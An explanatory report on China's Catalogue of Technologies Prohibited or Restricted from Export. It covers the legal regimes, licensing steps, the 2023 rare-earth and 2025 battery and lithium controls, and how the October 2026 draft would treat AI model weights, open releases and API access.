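# China's export restrictions on rare-earth, battery and other leading technologies as a precedent for AI model weights

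## How does China restrict the export of know-how?

China controls the export of technology separately from the export of goods. Since 2001 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its Ministry of Science and Technology have kept a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, a list of methods, designs and processes that may leave the country only with permission, or not at all. Many entries are of interest mainly to a single trade, and over the years these have included plant growth regulators, bulk material handling and the techniques of traditional Chinese architecture. But the ministries have also controlled technologies in industries that the rest of the world depends on. They rewrote the entry on rare-earth processing in December 2023 and added battery cathode materials and lithium extraction in July 2025. On 16 October 2026 they proposed 40 more entries, 23 of them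 in artificial intelligence. The AI entries would cover the largest and most capable models.

Chinese firms led the world in rare earths and batteries when China introduced those controls. Whether China will also restrict exports of AI models, which its companies have so far often offered as free downloads, depends partly on what the controls can cover. The law behind them was developed with factories and patents in mind.

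### Goods and know-how

A government can restrict exports of a good, such as a rare-earth magnet, separately from the know-how to separate the ore, refine the metal and press the powder into a magnet. A country that stops exporting magnets immediately hurts both its customers and its own magnet makers. If it withholds only the know-how, its customers can keep buying magnets but find it harder to build a rival industry. The catalogue restricts only know-how. In MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of official questions and answers on the October 2026 draft, the ministry said the controls do not cover products made with a listed technology.

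Equipment and know-how are hard to separate when a machine embodies the method. For solar power, the draft also covers the core equipment that carries a listed technology. MOFCOM explained that solar know-how tends to leave the country with a production line and the people who install and tune it.

Chinese law defines technology exports broadly enough to cover know-how that leaves the country without any shipment of goods. Under Article 2 of the State Council's *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Technology Import and Export* (2020), a technology export is any transfer from inside China to outside it "by way of trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation". This includes selling a patent or patent application, licensing a patent, transferring technical secrets, providing technical services, and other means. A Chinese battery maker therefore exports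 technology if it sells its process abroad, contributes the process as capital to a joint venture in Europe, or sends engineers abroad to get a customer's plant running.

MOFCOM's announcement of the October 2026 draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), also covers changes of ownership. Its list of transfers that firms must register includes a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of a technology in China. This seems to mean that a foreign buyer can trigger the rules by acquiring a Chinese company, even if no drawing or file moves.

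### Two legal systems

Two bodies of law govern such transfers. The catalogue falls under the older one, which rests on the Foreign Trade Law of 1994 and on the technology import and export regulations first issued in 2001 by the State Council, China's cabinet. In the side-by-side text of the law compiled by Wei (2025) in *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)*, Article 16 permits the free import and export of goods and technology unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. Article 18 sets out the grounds for prohibiting or restricting trade. Article 20 assigns MOFCOM and other ministries to draw up catalogues based on those grounds, and allows temporary controls on technologies outside the catalogues if the State Council approves. Article 21 requires a licence for any restricted technology.

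The legislature expanded those grounds when it revised the law on 27 December 2025, with effect from 1 March 2026. It added a catch-all clause that lets the state act in "any other circumstances" that require it. *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation*, a newsletter analysis by Geopolitechs, points out that officials who rely on this clause need not tie it to any particular statute or treaty. A smaller change in Wei's comparison may matter as much here. The old law allowed limits on imports to establish a domestic industry or speed up its growth. The new wording has the same purpose but doesn't mention imports, so on its face the state can now also restrict technology exports to build up an industry at home.

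The catalogue's own principles are narrower. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the July 2025 version as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. It opens with the same grounds for prohibiting technologies as for restricting them: national security, the public interest and public morality; human, animal and plant health and the environment; other laws; and treaties. The principles therefore don't show whether a technology will be prohibited or only restricted. A technological lead is not one of the grounds. But CSET took the 2025 battery entries as a sign that China was confident it led the world in that field, and MOFCOM promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

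The other system, dual-use controls, covers goods, technologies and services that have both civilian and military uses. It is based on the Export Control Law of 2020, and the State Council added detailed regulations in 2024. *China's New Export Control Regulations* (Geopolitechs, 2024) says the 2020 law made national security the first aim of export control, ahead of the older aim of preventing the spread of nuclear and other weapons. MOFCOM applied these controls to gallium, germanium and graphite in 2023, and also to some drones.

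A dual-use control can follow an item after it has left China. Under Article 49 of the 2024 regulations, in Geopolitechs' translation, MOFCOM "may require" foreigners to comply when they pass on certain Chinese dual-use items, foreign products that contain such items, or foreign products made with certain Chinese technologies. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and arms control, the ministry used this discretion for some critical materials in October 2025, at the height of a trade dispute with the United States, and soon afterwards suspended the measure for a year under an agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi. The technology regulations behind the catalogue have no such rule. Under them, an export is a movement out of China, so a later transfer of the process from one foreign company to another does not count as an export.

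Unlike the technology catalogue, the dual-use system lets the government openly target a particular country or company. In December 2024 MOFCOM banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and in January 2026 it banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users. SIPRI calls this use of the controls retaliatory and coercive. A catalogue entry names a technology and applies to every destination, though MOFCOM can still grant a licence for one buyer and refuse it for another. The ministry describes revisions to the catalogue as routine and not directed at any country.

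MOFCOM leads on both the catalogue, with the science ministry, and dual-use items, with the customs administration. Each year MOFCOM and customs issue a joint list of dual-use items that need a licence, most recently in MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公布2026年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025). The same MOFCOM bureau handles work under both regimes. It published the October 2026 draft and issued the June 2026 dual-use order, MOFCOM (2026), that put 20 Japanese organisations on a control list. The regimes also overlap in subject matter, because dual-use controls extend to technology. Since 2023 China has restricted a growing number of critical materials along with the techniques for producing them. Beijing can therefore often restrict the same know-how under either regime.

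### Three classes and one licence

China sorts technologies into three classes for export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) to export restricted ones. They can export technologies outside the catalogue without a licence but must still register the contract, according to the law firm Covington's summary of the 2023 revision. Under the 2001 text of the regulations, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in English, the authority has three working days to complete the registration, and the contract is valid even if it is not registered.

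The procedure for restricted technology is much more demanding. A Chinese firm that wants to license its process for making battery cathodes to a carmaker in Hungary, for example, may not yet promise the carmaker anything binding. It must first apply to its province's commerce department, which handles such cases under MOFCOM's authority. The applicant must be an entity registered in China, so Covington advises foreign companies to apply through a Chinese subsidiary or hire an export agent.

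The commerce authorities then examine the technology with the science and technology authorities, and have thirty working days to decide. If the technology might involve state secrets, it goes through a separate confidentiality review. The regulations contain no checklist for this stage. The closest thing to a test is Article 4's general requirement that technology trade should comply with the state's industrial, scientific and social policies and promote China's own technical progress, which leaves officials plenty of room to refuse.

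If the answer is yes, the firm receives a letter of intent for a technology export licence. It may then open substantive negotiations with the carmaker and sign a contract, but not before. It submits the signed contract to the authorities with the letter of intent, a list of the technical information that it will hand over, and proof of both parties' legal status. The authorities have another fifteen working days to check that the contract is genuine. They then issue the licence, and the contract takes effect that day. The firm also needs the licence for its dealings with banks, the tax office and customs. If the two companies later change the main terms of their contract, they must go through the process again.

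The deadlines for the two reviews add up to nine weeks, not counting the negotiation between them. They come from the original regulations, which the State Council has since amended three times, but Covington described the same sequence of letter, contract and licence at the end of 2023. The two ministries set out the procedure in more detail in a joint 2009 rule (China Justice Observer, *Measures for the Administration of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (2009)*).

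A firm that skips these steps risks prosecution for smuggling, illegal business operation or leaking state secrets. Milder cases lead to a fine, and the revised Foreign Trade Law raised the amounts. According to Geopolitechs, the fine is now one to five times the illegal gains if they exceed 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and at most 500,000 yuan otherwise.

### The revisions so far

The ministries went for long periods without revising the catalogue, but have revised it more often recently. The state broadcaster CGTN's report *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* lists the revision dates up to 2025.

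- **2001:** The ministries published the first catalogue.
- **2008:** They revised it for the first time.
- **August 2020:** They added AI and network-security technologies, while the Trump administration was trying to ban Chinese-owned apps in the United States.
- **December 2023:** They cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 and changed the terms of 37 others, including the one on rare earths.
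- **July 2025:** They added battery cathode technology and new lithium-processing techniques, and dropped three entries on architecture and building.
- **October 2026 (draft):** They proposed 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power, with public comment until 15 November.

China has removed controls as well as added them. In 2023 the ministries deleted 34 entries from the catalogue and added four, according to Covington, in the same revision that dealt with rare earths. That revision took a year to go from the draft of December 2022 to the final text. In 2026 the ministries asked for information before the final text was ready. Since 16 October, under what they call interim registration, any firm that plans to export one of the 40 listed technologies has had to register the transfer beforehand. MOFCOM also included exports that had already begun but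 were not yet complete.

### Model weights, open releases and API access

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model gives good answers. The program that uses them is short by comparison. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run, copy or further train the model without help from the company that made it. The file is also easy to move. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reported for the Associated Press that the October 2026 draft could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

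A company can offer its model in two main ways. In an open-weight release, it publishes the weights for anyone to download. With access through an application programming interface (API), it keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. API access is much like selling magnets, because the customer receives the output and has to return for more. An open-weight release is more like handing over a working magnet factory that can be freely copied, though without the training data and methods used to build the model.

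MOFCOM draws a similar line. It explained in October that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to abroad. A Chinese company that installs a restricted model on a customer's machines in another country is exporting technology and comes under the licensing rules. It is not exporting technology if it serves the same model through an API, app, website or online software subscription, or if it puts a lightweight version on a user's own device.

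An open-weight release sends the weights abroad, but it fits poorly into a procedure designed around a contract. Licence applicants must submit a signed agreement and proof of both parties' identities. For interim registration, they must list the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. A company that posts weights for anyone to download has no counterparty to name and no price to report, and if it breaks the rules, there may be no illegal gains to multiply when setting a fine. For the AI entries, MOFCOM proposes to exclude whatever is already public and to give new open-source releases an automatic licence, granted on filing without reviewing each case.

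## What did the 2023 rare-earth technology ban do?

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need, often in small amounts, for magnets, lasers, catalysts and other products. China banned exports of separation technology in 2008 and extended the ban to magnet-making technology in December 2023. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export some of the metals and the magnets that contain them. The licence requirement stopped some car production abroad within weeks. The 2023 ban had no comparable effect, and much of it was not new.

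### From ore to magnet

The most important use of rare earths is in permanent magnets, which drive the motors of electric cars. The strongest kind is an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. A country that wants to make such magnets from its own ore has to master four steps: extraction, separation, metal making and magnet making.

Miners extract rare earths from hard rock or from clay. With rock, they crush the ore, concentrate the rare-earth minerals and treat them with acid or alkali until the metals dissolve. In southern China, the elements are loosely bound to clay, and miners wash them out with a salt solution. These clays are unusually rich in heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which help a magnet keep its strength in a hot motor.

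The solution from this step contains many rare earths, which are very difficult to separate. Their atoms are almost the same size and usually carry the same charge, so they react in nearly the same way. Refiners separate them by solvent extraction, stirring the solution with an oily liquid containing a compound that binds heavier elements slightly more strongly than lighter ones. After the liquids settle into layers, the oil contains a slightly higher proportion of the heavier elements than the water does. Refiners repeat this in a long row of tanks, with the oil and water flowing in opposite directions.

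The row has to be long because each tank separates the elements only slightly. If each tank raises the ratio of neodymium to its neighbour praseodymium by a factor of 1.5, a refiner who starts with equal amounts needs about 17 tanks to produce neodymium of 99.9% purity. That purity requires a ratio of about 1,000 to 1, and 1.5 to the power of 17 is 985. Purifying the praseodymium takes about 17 more tanks. This total is the theoretical minimum, for a plant that never draws off any product. Working plants need far more tanks, and they have other elements to separate as well.

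Separation yields oxides, which workers turn into metal by dissolving them in molten salt and passing a strong electric current through it. The equipment controls that MOFCOM announced in October 2025 indicate the scale of the equipment used, covering electrolytic cells that run at 6,000 to 30,000 amperes and extraction tanks with mixing chambers of up to 14.2 cubic metres.

The magnet maker melts the rare-earth metal with iron and boron, then grinds the alloy into grains a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A magnetic field lines up the grains while a press forms them into a block. A furnace then fuses the grains. Oxygen ruins the powder, and the powder can catch fire in air, so the factory has to keep air out for much of the process.

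Much of this is in textbooks, but running a plant takes practical knowledge that is harder to write down. Each mine's ore has its own mix of elements and impurities, so an operator can't simply copy another plant's settings, and a separation line can take weeks to settle after a change. In the 1970s Chinese chemists led by Xu Guangxian worked out how to calculate the design of a whole line of tanks in advance, and Chinese firms have had decades to improve on it. Western companies have struggled to use solvent extraction, partly because of its technical complexity, according to The Hindu's report on the 2023 ban.

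China's share of world rare-earth output is larger in the later production steps than in mining. CISTEC's *中国商務部によるレアアース 73項目の輸出報告の義務化について* (2023), a briefing by a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, puts China's 2022 share at nearly 70% of mining and nearly 85% of processing. For heavy rare earths, whose main deposits are in southern China, the Japanese economy ministry put China's share of refining at almost 100%. These figures generally count metal making as part of processing. CISTEC puts China's share of neodymium magnet production at 84% and Japan's at 15%.

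More recent figures are higher. Australian Mining Review's *China suspends ban on exports to US* (2025) put China's share above 90% for both processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), published three years after the ban, also put its share of refining above 90%. These figures don't suggest that China's share fell, but they don't prove that it rose either, because the sources may not all count the same things.

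### What the 2023 revision changed

Constantine Karayannopoulos, a former chief executive of the Canadian company Neo Performance Materials, told Reuters in December 2023 that China had been withholding rare-earth technology for years and that the announcement only made official what everyone already knew. He was right that China had been withholding separation technology, but that ban was already official. The catalogue that MOFCOM and the science ministry issued in 2008 prohibited exports of the main separation processes. When the ministries next adjusted the catalogue, in 2020, MOFCOM listed nine changes to the prohibited technologies, but none concerned rare earths, so the 2008 wording stood for 15 years.

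The numbering is also evidence that the rare-earth entry predates 2023. In MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), the first two digits of an entry's number stand for the year in which the ministries announced the technology's inclusion. The rare-earth entry is 083201J, with 08 for 2008 and J for prohibited. The number for human gene editing, which was new in 2023, begins with 23.

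The wording did change, and not always towards stricter control.

| Technology | 2008 catalogue | December 2023 catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Prohibited: continuous separation by extraction, and making single rare earths at least 99% pure | Prohibited: extraction and separation processes in general |
| Metals and alloys | Prohibited: alloys and products made from them | Prohibited: metals and alloys |
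| Magnets | Not named | Prohibited: samarium-cobalt, neodymium-iron-boron and cerium magnets |
| Calcium oxyborates (used in laser crystals) | Not named | Prohibited |
| Making the extractants for separation | Prohibited | Restricted |
| Adding rare earths to other metals | Prohibited | Restricted |
| Leaching rare earths from clay deposits | Prohibited | Restricted |
| Other mining, ore processing and smelting | Not named | Restricted |

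The most important addition was magnet making, although officials could perhaps have refused an application to export magnet technology before 2023. The 2008 entry prohibited technology for making rare-earth alloys "and their products", and a neodymium magnet is a product of such an alloy. The prohibition is now explicit. The ministries also dropped the purity threshold for separation and named the production of pure metals. However, a Chinese company can now apply for a licence to export the recipe for an extractant, which it could not do before.

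The December 2022 draft already contained the final text's rare-earth prohibitions, so foreign companies had a year's warning. CISTEC noticed at the draft stage that some rare-earth items had moved from prohibited to restricted, but judged that the revision tightened the rules overall.

By then China had long led the industry. From 1985 the government refunded taxes on rare-earth exports, which helped Chinese producers win foreign markets. It ended the refunds in 2005 and began to tax exports of ores and oxides in November 2006. The 2008 ban on separation technology came just after the state turned from promoting rare-earth exports to holding them back.

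China led in rare-earth magnets well before it explicitly banned the export of magnet technology. The Chinese government's *稀土行业发展规划（2016-2020年）* (2016), a five-year plan for the industry, put China's output of the main rare-earth materials, including magnetic ones, at more than 70% of the world total. The ministries named magnet technology in the catalogue in 2023.

### Licences for metals and magnets

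In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, MOFCOM restricted the goods themselves under the dual-use system. Since then exporters have needed licences, granted case by case, for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and for magnets that contain the controlled elements. Neodymium was not on the list, but many of the neodymium magnets in car motors also contain dysprosium or terbium, so the licences affected a large part of the magnet trade.

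China approved export licences slowly at first. Chinese customs recorded magnet exports of about 1,240 tonnes in May 2025, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week that month because it had run out of magnets. The price agency Argus reported that the price of dysprosium had tripled in Europe to about $850 a kilogram, while the price inside China rose far less. China had enough of the metal, but exporters could not ship it without a licence.

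The shock eased as officials approved more applications. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade measures worldwide, notes that China reportedly granted a licence to the magnet maker JL MAG in June. By August, monthly magnet exports were back above 6,000 tonnes.

China also tried to control what foreign customers did with the metals. Geopolitechs, citing South Korean media, reports that the Chinese government wrote to Korean makers of transformers, batteries, displays and other products soon after the April controls. The government reportedly told them to stop exporting equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military and its contractors, and threatened sanctions if they did not.

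### The October 2025 announcements

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM announced much broader controls. It added five elements (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), along with production equipment and raw materials such as extractants. Two other announcements, numbers 61 and 62, dealt with foreign-made products and with know-how.

Announcement 61 was meant to extend China's export controls to goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths or Chinese methods. The text, which CSET translated as MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before exporting certain magnets, parts and coating materials from one foreign country to another if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. For example, a German company selling a $1,000 magnet assembly to Mexico would have needed a licence if it contained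 $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The rule also covered listed products that foreign firms made from Chinese rare earths using rare-earth processing technology. Geopolitechs interprets this as meaning technology from China, and compares the provision with US rules on foreign products made with American technology.

MOFCOM said that it would in principle refuse licences for military users. It planned to decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for research on artificial intelligence with potential military uses. The control covered materials that AI developers' suppliers need, but not the AI models themselves.

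Announcement 62 put rare-earth know-how under the dual-use system as well as the catalogue. MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 62 号 公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025) required exporters to get a licence for technology used in mining, separation, metal making, magnet making and recycling. The controls covered the technology's drawings, process settings and simulation data, and the skills for installing, tuning and repairing a production line. Exporters also needed a licence for any unlisted item that they knew would materially help a rare-earth operation abroad.

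Announcement 62 requires licences for some technologies that the catalogue already prohibited, but it also filled gaps in the catalogue. It covers recycling and the servicing of production lines, which the 2023 rare-earth entry doesn't mention. It also barred Chinese people from giving unlicensed help to rare-earth operations abroad.

Cheng Hui, a researcher at an institute under MOFCOM, defended the technology controls by pointing to China's global lead in mining methods, high-purity separation and high-performance magnets. Cheng said China needed the controls to keep its place at the top of the value chain and to protect its own industries.

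MOFCOM exempted three kinds of knowledge from Announcement 62: technology already in the public domain, basic scientific research, and whatever an ordinary patent application requires. The next sentence of the announcement, as given in ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls*, sets a penalty for anyone who discloses controlled technology to an unspecified audience without a licence. So a Chinese engineer could send a published paper on solvent extraction to a colleague in Australia, but would need a licence to post a plant's unpublished settings online. For a company that wants to release a model's weights, the disclosure penalty would matter more than the exemption, because the weights are not public until the company releases them.

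### The suspension

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended six of the October announcements from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026, before most of the measures had taken effect (Jones Day, 2025). The controls on equipment and on the five extra elements were due to start on 8 November, and the rules for foreign-made products in Announcement 61 were due to start on 1 December. Only Announcement 62 and the part of Announcement 61 on re-exports of Chinese-made items were already in force, and they had applied for 29 days.

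On 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension was due to expire, MOFCOM extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, as part of a wider set of trade concessions while the two governments negotiated. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the ministry's statement as short and without other details. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) confirms that the extension covers the same six announcements. As of early December 2026, the October controls remain suspended, and they will return on 11 January unless China extends the suspension again or withdraws the controls.

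The truce did not suspend the older restrictions. The April 2025 licence requirements for seven elements were still in force on 1 December 2026, according to Global Rift. The 2023 ban was also still in force, since the catalogue that contains it was not among the suspended measures.

### How far have other countries rebuilt the industry?

Rare-earth production outside China was growing before the 2023 revision. Companies elsewhere produced about 90,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in 2022, roughly four times as much as in 2015, according to Financial Times figures that CISTEC cites. China doubled its output over the same period, to 200,000 tonnes. Much of the foreign growth was in mining, and the United States still sent ore to China for processing and bought back the processed material.

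A few companies have since made progress with the later steps. Most of their figures date from 2025.

- **Separation:** The Australian company Lynas has separated rare earths in Malaysia for more than a decade, and made about 6,560 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in the year to June 2025. In May 2025 it also produced dysprosium oxide there, the first commercial production of a separated heavy rare earth outside China. MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California, made 1,294 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in 2024.
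- **Magnets:** MP built a factory in Texas with an initial capacity of about 1,000 tonnes a year. Neo opened one in Estonia in September 2025, with a capacity of 2,000 tonnes.

China exported about 58,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2024, so even at full output the two new factories could replace only about a twentieth of that.

The timing gives little reason to blame the technology ban for the slow progress. Lynas built its separation plant when China already prohibited exports of the main separation processes, so the ban didn't make separation impossible elsewhere, though it may help explain why so few companies managed it. Magnet makers depended even less on Chinese know-how, because Japanese and American researchers had invented the neodymium magnet in the early 1980s.

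Ordinary competition explains much of the rest. Chinese factories made magnets more cheaply than Japanese factories did and kept adding capacity. In January 2023, eleven months before the ministries named magnet technology in the catalogue, Japan's economy ministry warned that Japanese companies' share of the world market would fall below 10% by 2025 if nothing changed. New mines are also slow to open, usually taking more than 15 years from discovery to first production, according to the International Energy Agency.

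The ban could still have done harm that trade statistics would not show. Digitimes described its purpose in 2023 as thwarting attempts to build an industry outside China. If the ban works, a foreign start-up cannot license a Chinese refiner's technology and has to spend extra years developing its own process. Nobody knows how many such deals there would have been without the ban, particularly as most separation technology had been unavailable from China since 2008. The 2023 revision caused no visible price or supply shock, but it probably hindered new magnet makers that had hoped to buy Chinese expertise.

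The effects of the April 2025 licences are much easier to see, and they include giving foreign governments a reason to pay for the rival industry that the technology ban was supposed to hold back. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to take a stake in MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide for ten years. MP agreed to build a second magnet factory, due to open in 2028, and raise its total capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. The company had planned its first factory years before the shortage, so the licences did not start the rebuilding, but they made it much easier to finance.

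## What did the 2025 battery and lithium controls do?

The battery entry of July 2025 was new, whereas much of the 2023 rare-earth ban restated a prohibition from 2008. It was also milder, because it prohibits nothing outright. Chinese firms now need a licence to export methods for making the best grades of one group of battery materials. Since then, a Chinese company has announced that it will further expand its cathode production in Indonesia, and Ford has started making batteries in Michigan with Chinese technology. An Indian conglomerate, however, reportedly lost a deal with a Chinese supplier. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls on batteries and the machines that make them, but suspended them the day before they were due to start.

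### Lithium iron phosphate

A lithium-ion battery works by moving lithium ions between two electrodes. When the battery powers a car, the ions leave the anode, which is usually graphite, cross a liquid and enter the crystals of the cathode. Electrons also travel from the anode to the cathode, but through the motor. Charging reverses both flows. The cathode material is usually the most expensive ingredient and largely determines how much energy the battery can hold.

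Manufacturers have mostly used cathodes containing nickel and cobalt for long-range cars. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathodes replace these metals with iron and phosphate, which are cheap and plentiful. LFP batteries also last longer and are less likely to catch fire, but they hold less energy per kilogram. According to Energy Connects' *Why Ford Is Expanding a Partnership With Top Chinese Battery Maker*, Ford chose LFP batteries to lower the price of its electric cars and found that they were also the preferred type for storing power on the grid.

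LFP technology came from North America. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas identified LFP as a cathode material in the 1990s, and researchers in Montreal helped make it practical by coating the particles with carbon to offset their poor conductivity. The American company A123 Systems sold LFP batteries for power tools and cars but went bankrupt in 2012, and the Chinese car-parts group Wanxiang bought most of the business. The owners of the main patents let Chinese manufacturers use LFP cheaply as long as they sold the batteries within China. Government subsidies for electric buses and cars gave those manufacturers a large home market in which to gain experience. By the time the patents expired, around 2022, the Chinese firms CATL and BYD had found ways to pack LFP cells more tightly, which made up for much of their lower energy density. Tesla said in October 2021 that it would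 switch its standard-range cars to LFP worldwide.

The International Energy Agency estimated that LFP made up nearly half of the world's electric-car battery capacity in 2024. China made almost all of it. Ford Authority's *China Throws Giant Wrench Into Ford EV Battery Plant Plans* (2025) says this is why Ford had to license the technology from a Chinese company. China's share of electric-vehicle and battery manufacturing as a whole is lower, at over 70%, according to Outlook Business' *Plugged Into China*. China also refines more than 90% of the natural graphite for anodes, according to CISTEC.

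### The July 2025 entries

The new catalogue entry, 252604X, has three parts. The first two cover methods for making cathode powder, and the third covers the chemicals that go into it.

A method for making LFP needs an export licence if the powder it produces has a compaction density of at least 2.58 grams per cubic centimetre, stores at least 160 milliamp-hours per gram, and gives back at least 97% of its first charge. The theoretical maximum for LFP is about 170 milliamp-hours per gram, so the storage threshold is about 94% of that maximum.

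Lithium manganese iron phosphate (LMFP) is a newer variant of LFP in which manganese replaces some of the iron and raises the voltage. Its thresholds are a density of 2.38 grams per cubic centimeter, a capacity of 155 milliamp-hours per gram, a first-charge efficiency of 95% and an average voltage of 3.85 volts. Iron delivers its charge at about 3.45 volts and manganese at about 4.1, so manganese must replace roughly 60% of the iron to reach that average. At the minimum values, LMFP holds about 10% more energy per gram than LFP.

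The third part covers methods for making iron phosphate, manganese iron phosphate, ferrous oxalate and two kinds of lithium phosphate. Quality conditions apply only to the iron phosphate, which must be dense and contain less than 10 parts per billion of magnetic impurities, since stray metal can short-circuit a cell. Ferrous oxalate seems to be on the list because it is used in the densest powders. The metals-data firm SMM describes a Chinese plant that will make 500,000 tonnes of ferrous oxalate a year for high-density LFP (*500,000 mt High-Compaction Density LFP Raw Material Project Officially Announced*, 2026).

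The entry covers the battery material, not the battery itself. CSET's translation refers to "battery preparation technology", which could suggest otherwise, but *China Revised Catalogue Of Technologies Prohibited Or Restricted From Export Again* (2025), by the Chinese law firm IP March, makes clear that the controlled step is making LFP for use in batteries. A company that buys LFP powder to build cells doesn't need any of the listed methods.

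The ministries also amended an existing entry on metals, which already included rare-earth mining. They added five lithium technologies:

- making lithium carbonate from spodumene, the main lithium ore;
- making lithium hydroxide from the same ore;
- producing and rolling lithium metal;
- extracting lithium from brine, including with adsorbents, materials that pick lithium out of salty water;
- purifying lithium solutions.

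None of these has a performance threshold. A Chinese engineering firm that designs a spodumene refinery for an Australian mine may therefore need a licence even if the process is ordinary. When the draft appeared, Adam Webb of the consultancy Benchmark Mineral Intelligence told Reuters that the controls could be a problem for Western lithium producers hoping to use Chinese technology.

The ministries changed which methods of recovering gallium, a metal used in advanced chips, are restricted. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium production, and small amounts build up in the liquid that refineries use to treat the ore. China's Ministry of Commerce restricted a "dissolution method" for recovering it in its 2023 catalogue. In July 2025 the entry was changed to cover ion exchange, resins and similar methods instead. The ministry said it was keeping up with technical developments. CISTEC's *中国における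 EV 用電池正極材料等の製造技術等の輸出規制について* (2025) interprets the change as an attempt to preserve China's lead in gallium production.

The three deletions were a ban on exporting certain traditional Chinese building techniques, a licence requirement for exporting others, and a licence requirement for exporting technology that controls the environment inside buildings. MOFCOM said it wanted to share the achievements of Chinese architecture with the world.

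### What a density threshold does

Compaction density is the mass of powder per cubic centimetre after pressing. It matters because space in a battery is limited. A manufacturer that switches from a powder of 2.40 g/cm³ to one of 2.58 g/cm³ can fit 7.5% more cathode material into the same volume.

High density is difficult to combine with the other two conditions. Large particles pack well, but lithium moves in and out of them slowly. Small particles with a carbon coating let it move faster, but they leave more gaps and carry more carbon, which stores no energy. To get both density and speed, a manufacturer has to mix particle sizes precisely and control how the particles grow in the furnace. The threshold therefore identifies producers with the most advanced methods without describing those methods.

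Chinese suppliers sort LFP into generations, largely by density. The labels vary between companies, but "fourth generation" usually means about 2.6 or more. A threshold of 2.58 therefore covers the newest material and leaves most older grades uncontrolled. Customers also care about density, and SMM's *Notice on Modifying and Adding Price Points* (2025) says that companies were paying more attention to how LFP prices varied with it.

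A fixed threshold becomes stricter as the industry improves. If most new factories are making powder above 2.58 in a few years, most new methods will need a licence unless the ministries raise the threshold. The precursor controls also limit what companies can share without a licence. A Chinese company needs no licence to help a foreign partner make second-generation LFP, but may need one to show the same partner how to make the iron phosphate for it.

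### From draft to final text

The ministries published the draft on 2 January 2025 and took comments until 1 February. The final text took effect on 15 July, the day they published it. CISTEC compared the two versions line by line.

| Technology | January 2025 draft | July 2025 final text | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFP powder | Density of 2.58 under a pressure of 300 megapascals | Density of 2.58 under 220 megapascals | Narrower |
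| LMFP powder | Density of 2.38 under 300 megapascals; first-charge efficiency of 90%; limits on capacity lost in fast discharge | Density of 2.38 under 220 megapascals; efficiency of 95%; no limits for fast discharge | Mostly narrower |
| Iron phosphate | Tap density (after shaking, without pressing) above 2.1 | Tap density above 1.2 | Broader |
| Lithium from brine | Direct extraction from unrefined brine | Extraction from brine | Broader |

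The final test presses the powder less hard than the draft's did, which leaves more air between the particles. A powder that just reached a density of 2.58 in the draft's test would therefore fall short in the final one, so makers of some of these borderline powders could now export their methods without a licence. In the iron phosphate condition, the ministries may have been correcting a typing error, since 1.2 is 2.1 with the digits reversed and few iron phosphate powders would reach 2.1.

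MOFCOM said it had consulted industry associations, companies and academics, but it did not explain each change. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025) translates the ministry's reasons for the revision. MOFCOM said cathode technology was increasingly used "in sensitive sectors", which it didn't name, and that requiring a licence would help balance development with security. More generally, it wanted to protect China's economic security and "development interests", a phrase broad enough to include keeping an industry in China.

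### The October 2025 controls

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM and the customs administration announced a second set of battery controls, this time under the dual-use system. MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 58 号* (2025) covers goods and machines as well as know-how.

- **Batteries:** rechargeable lithium-ion cells and packs that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, and the technology to make them. LFP cells usually store about 200 or less, so most would not need a licence.
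- **Cathode materials:** LFP with a density of at least 2.5 and a capacity of at least 156 milliamp-hours per gram, lithium-rich manganese cathodes, and the chemicals from which manufacturers make nickel cathodes.
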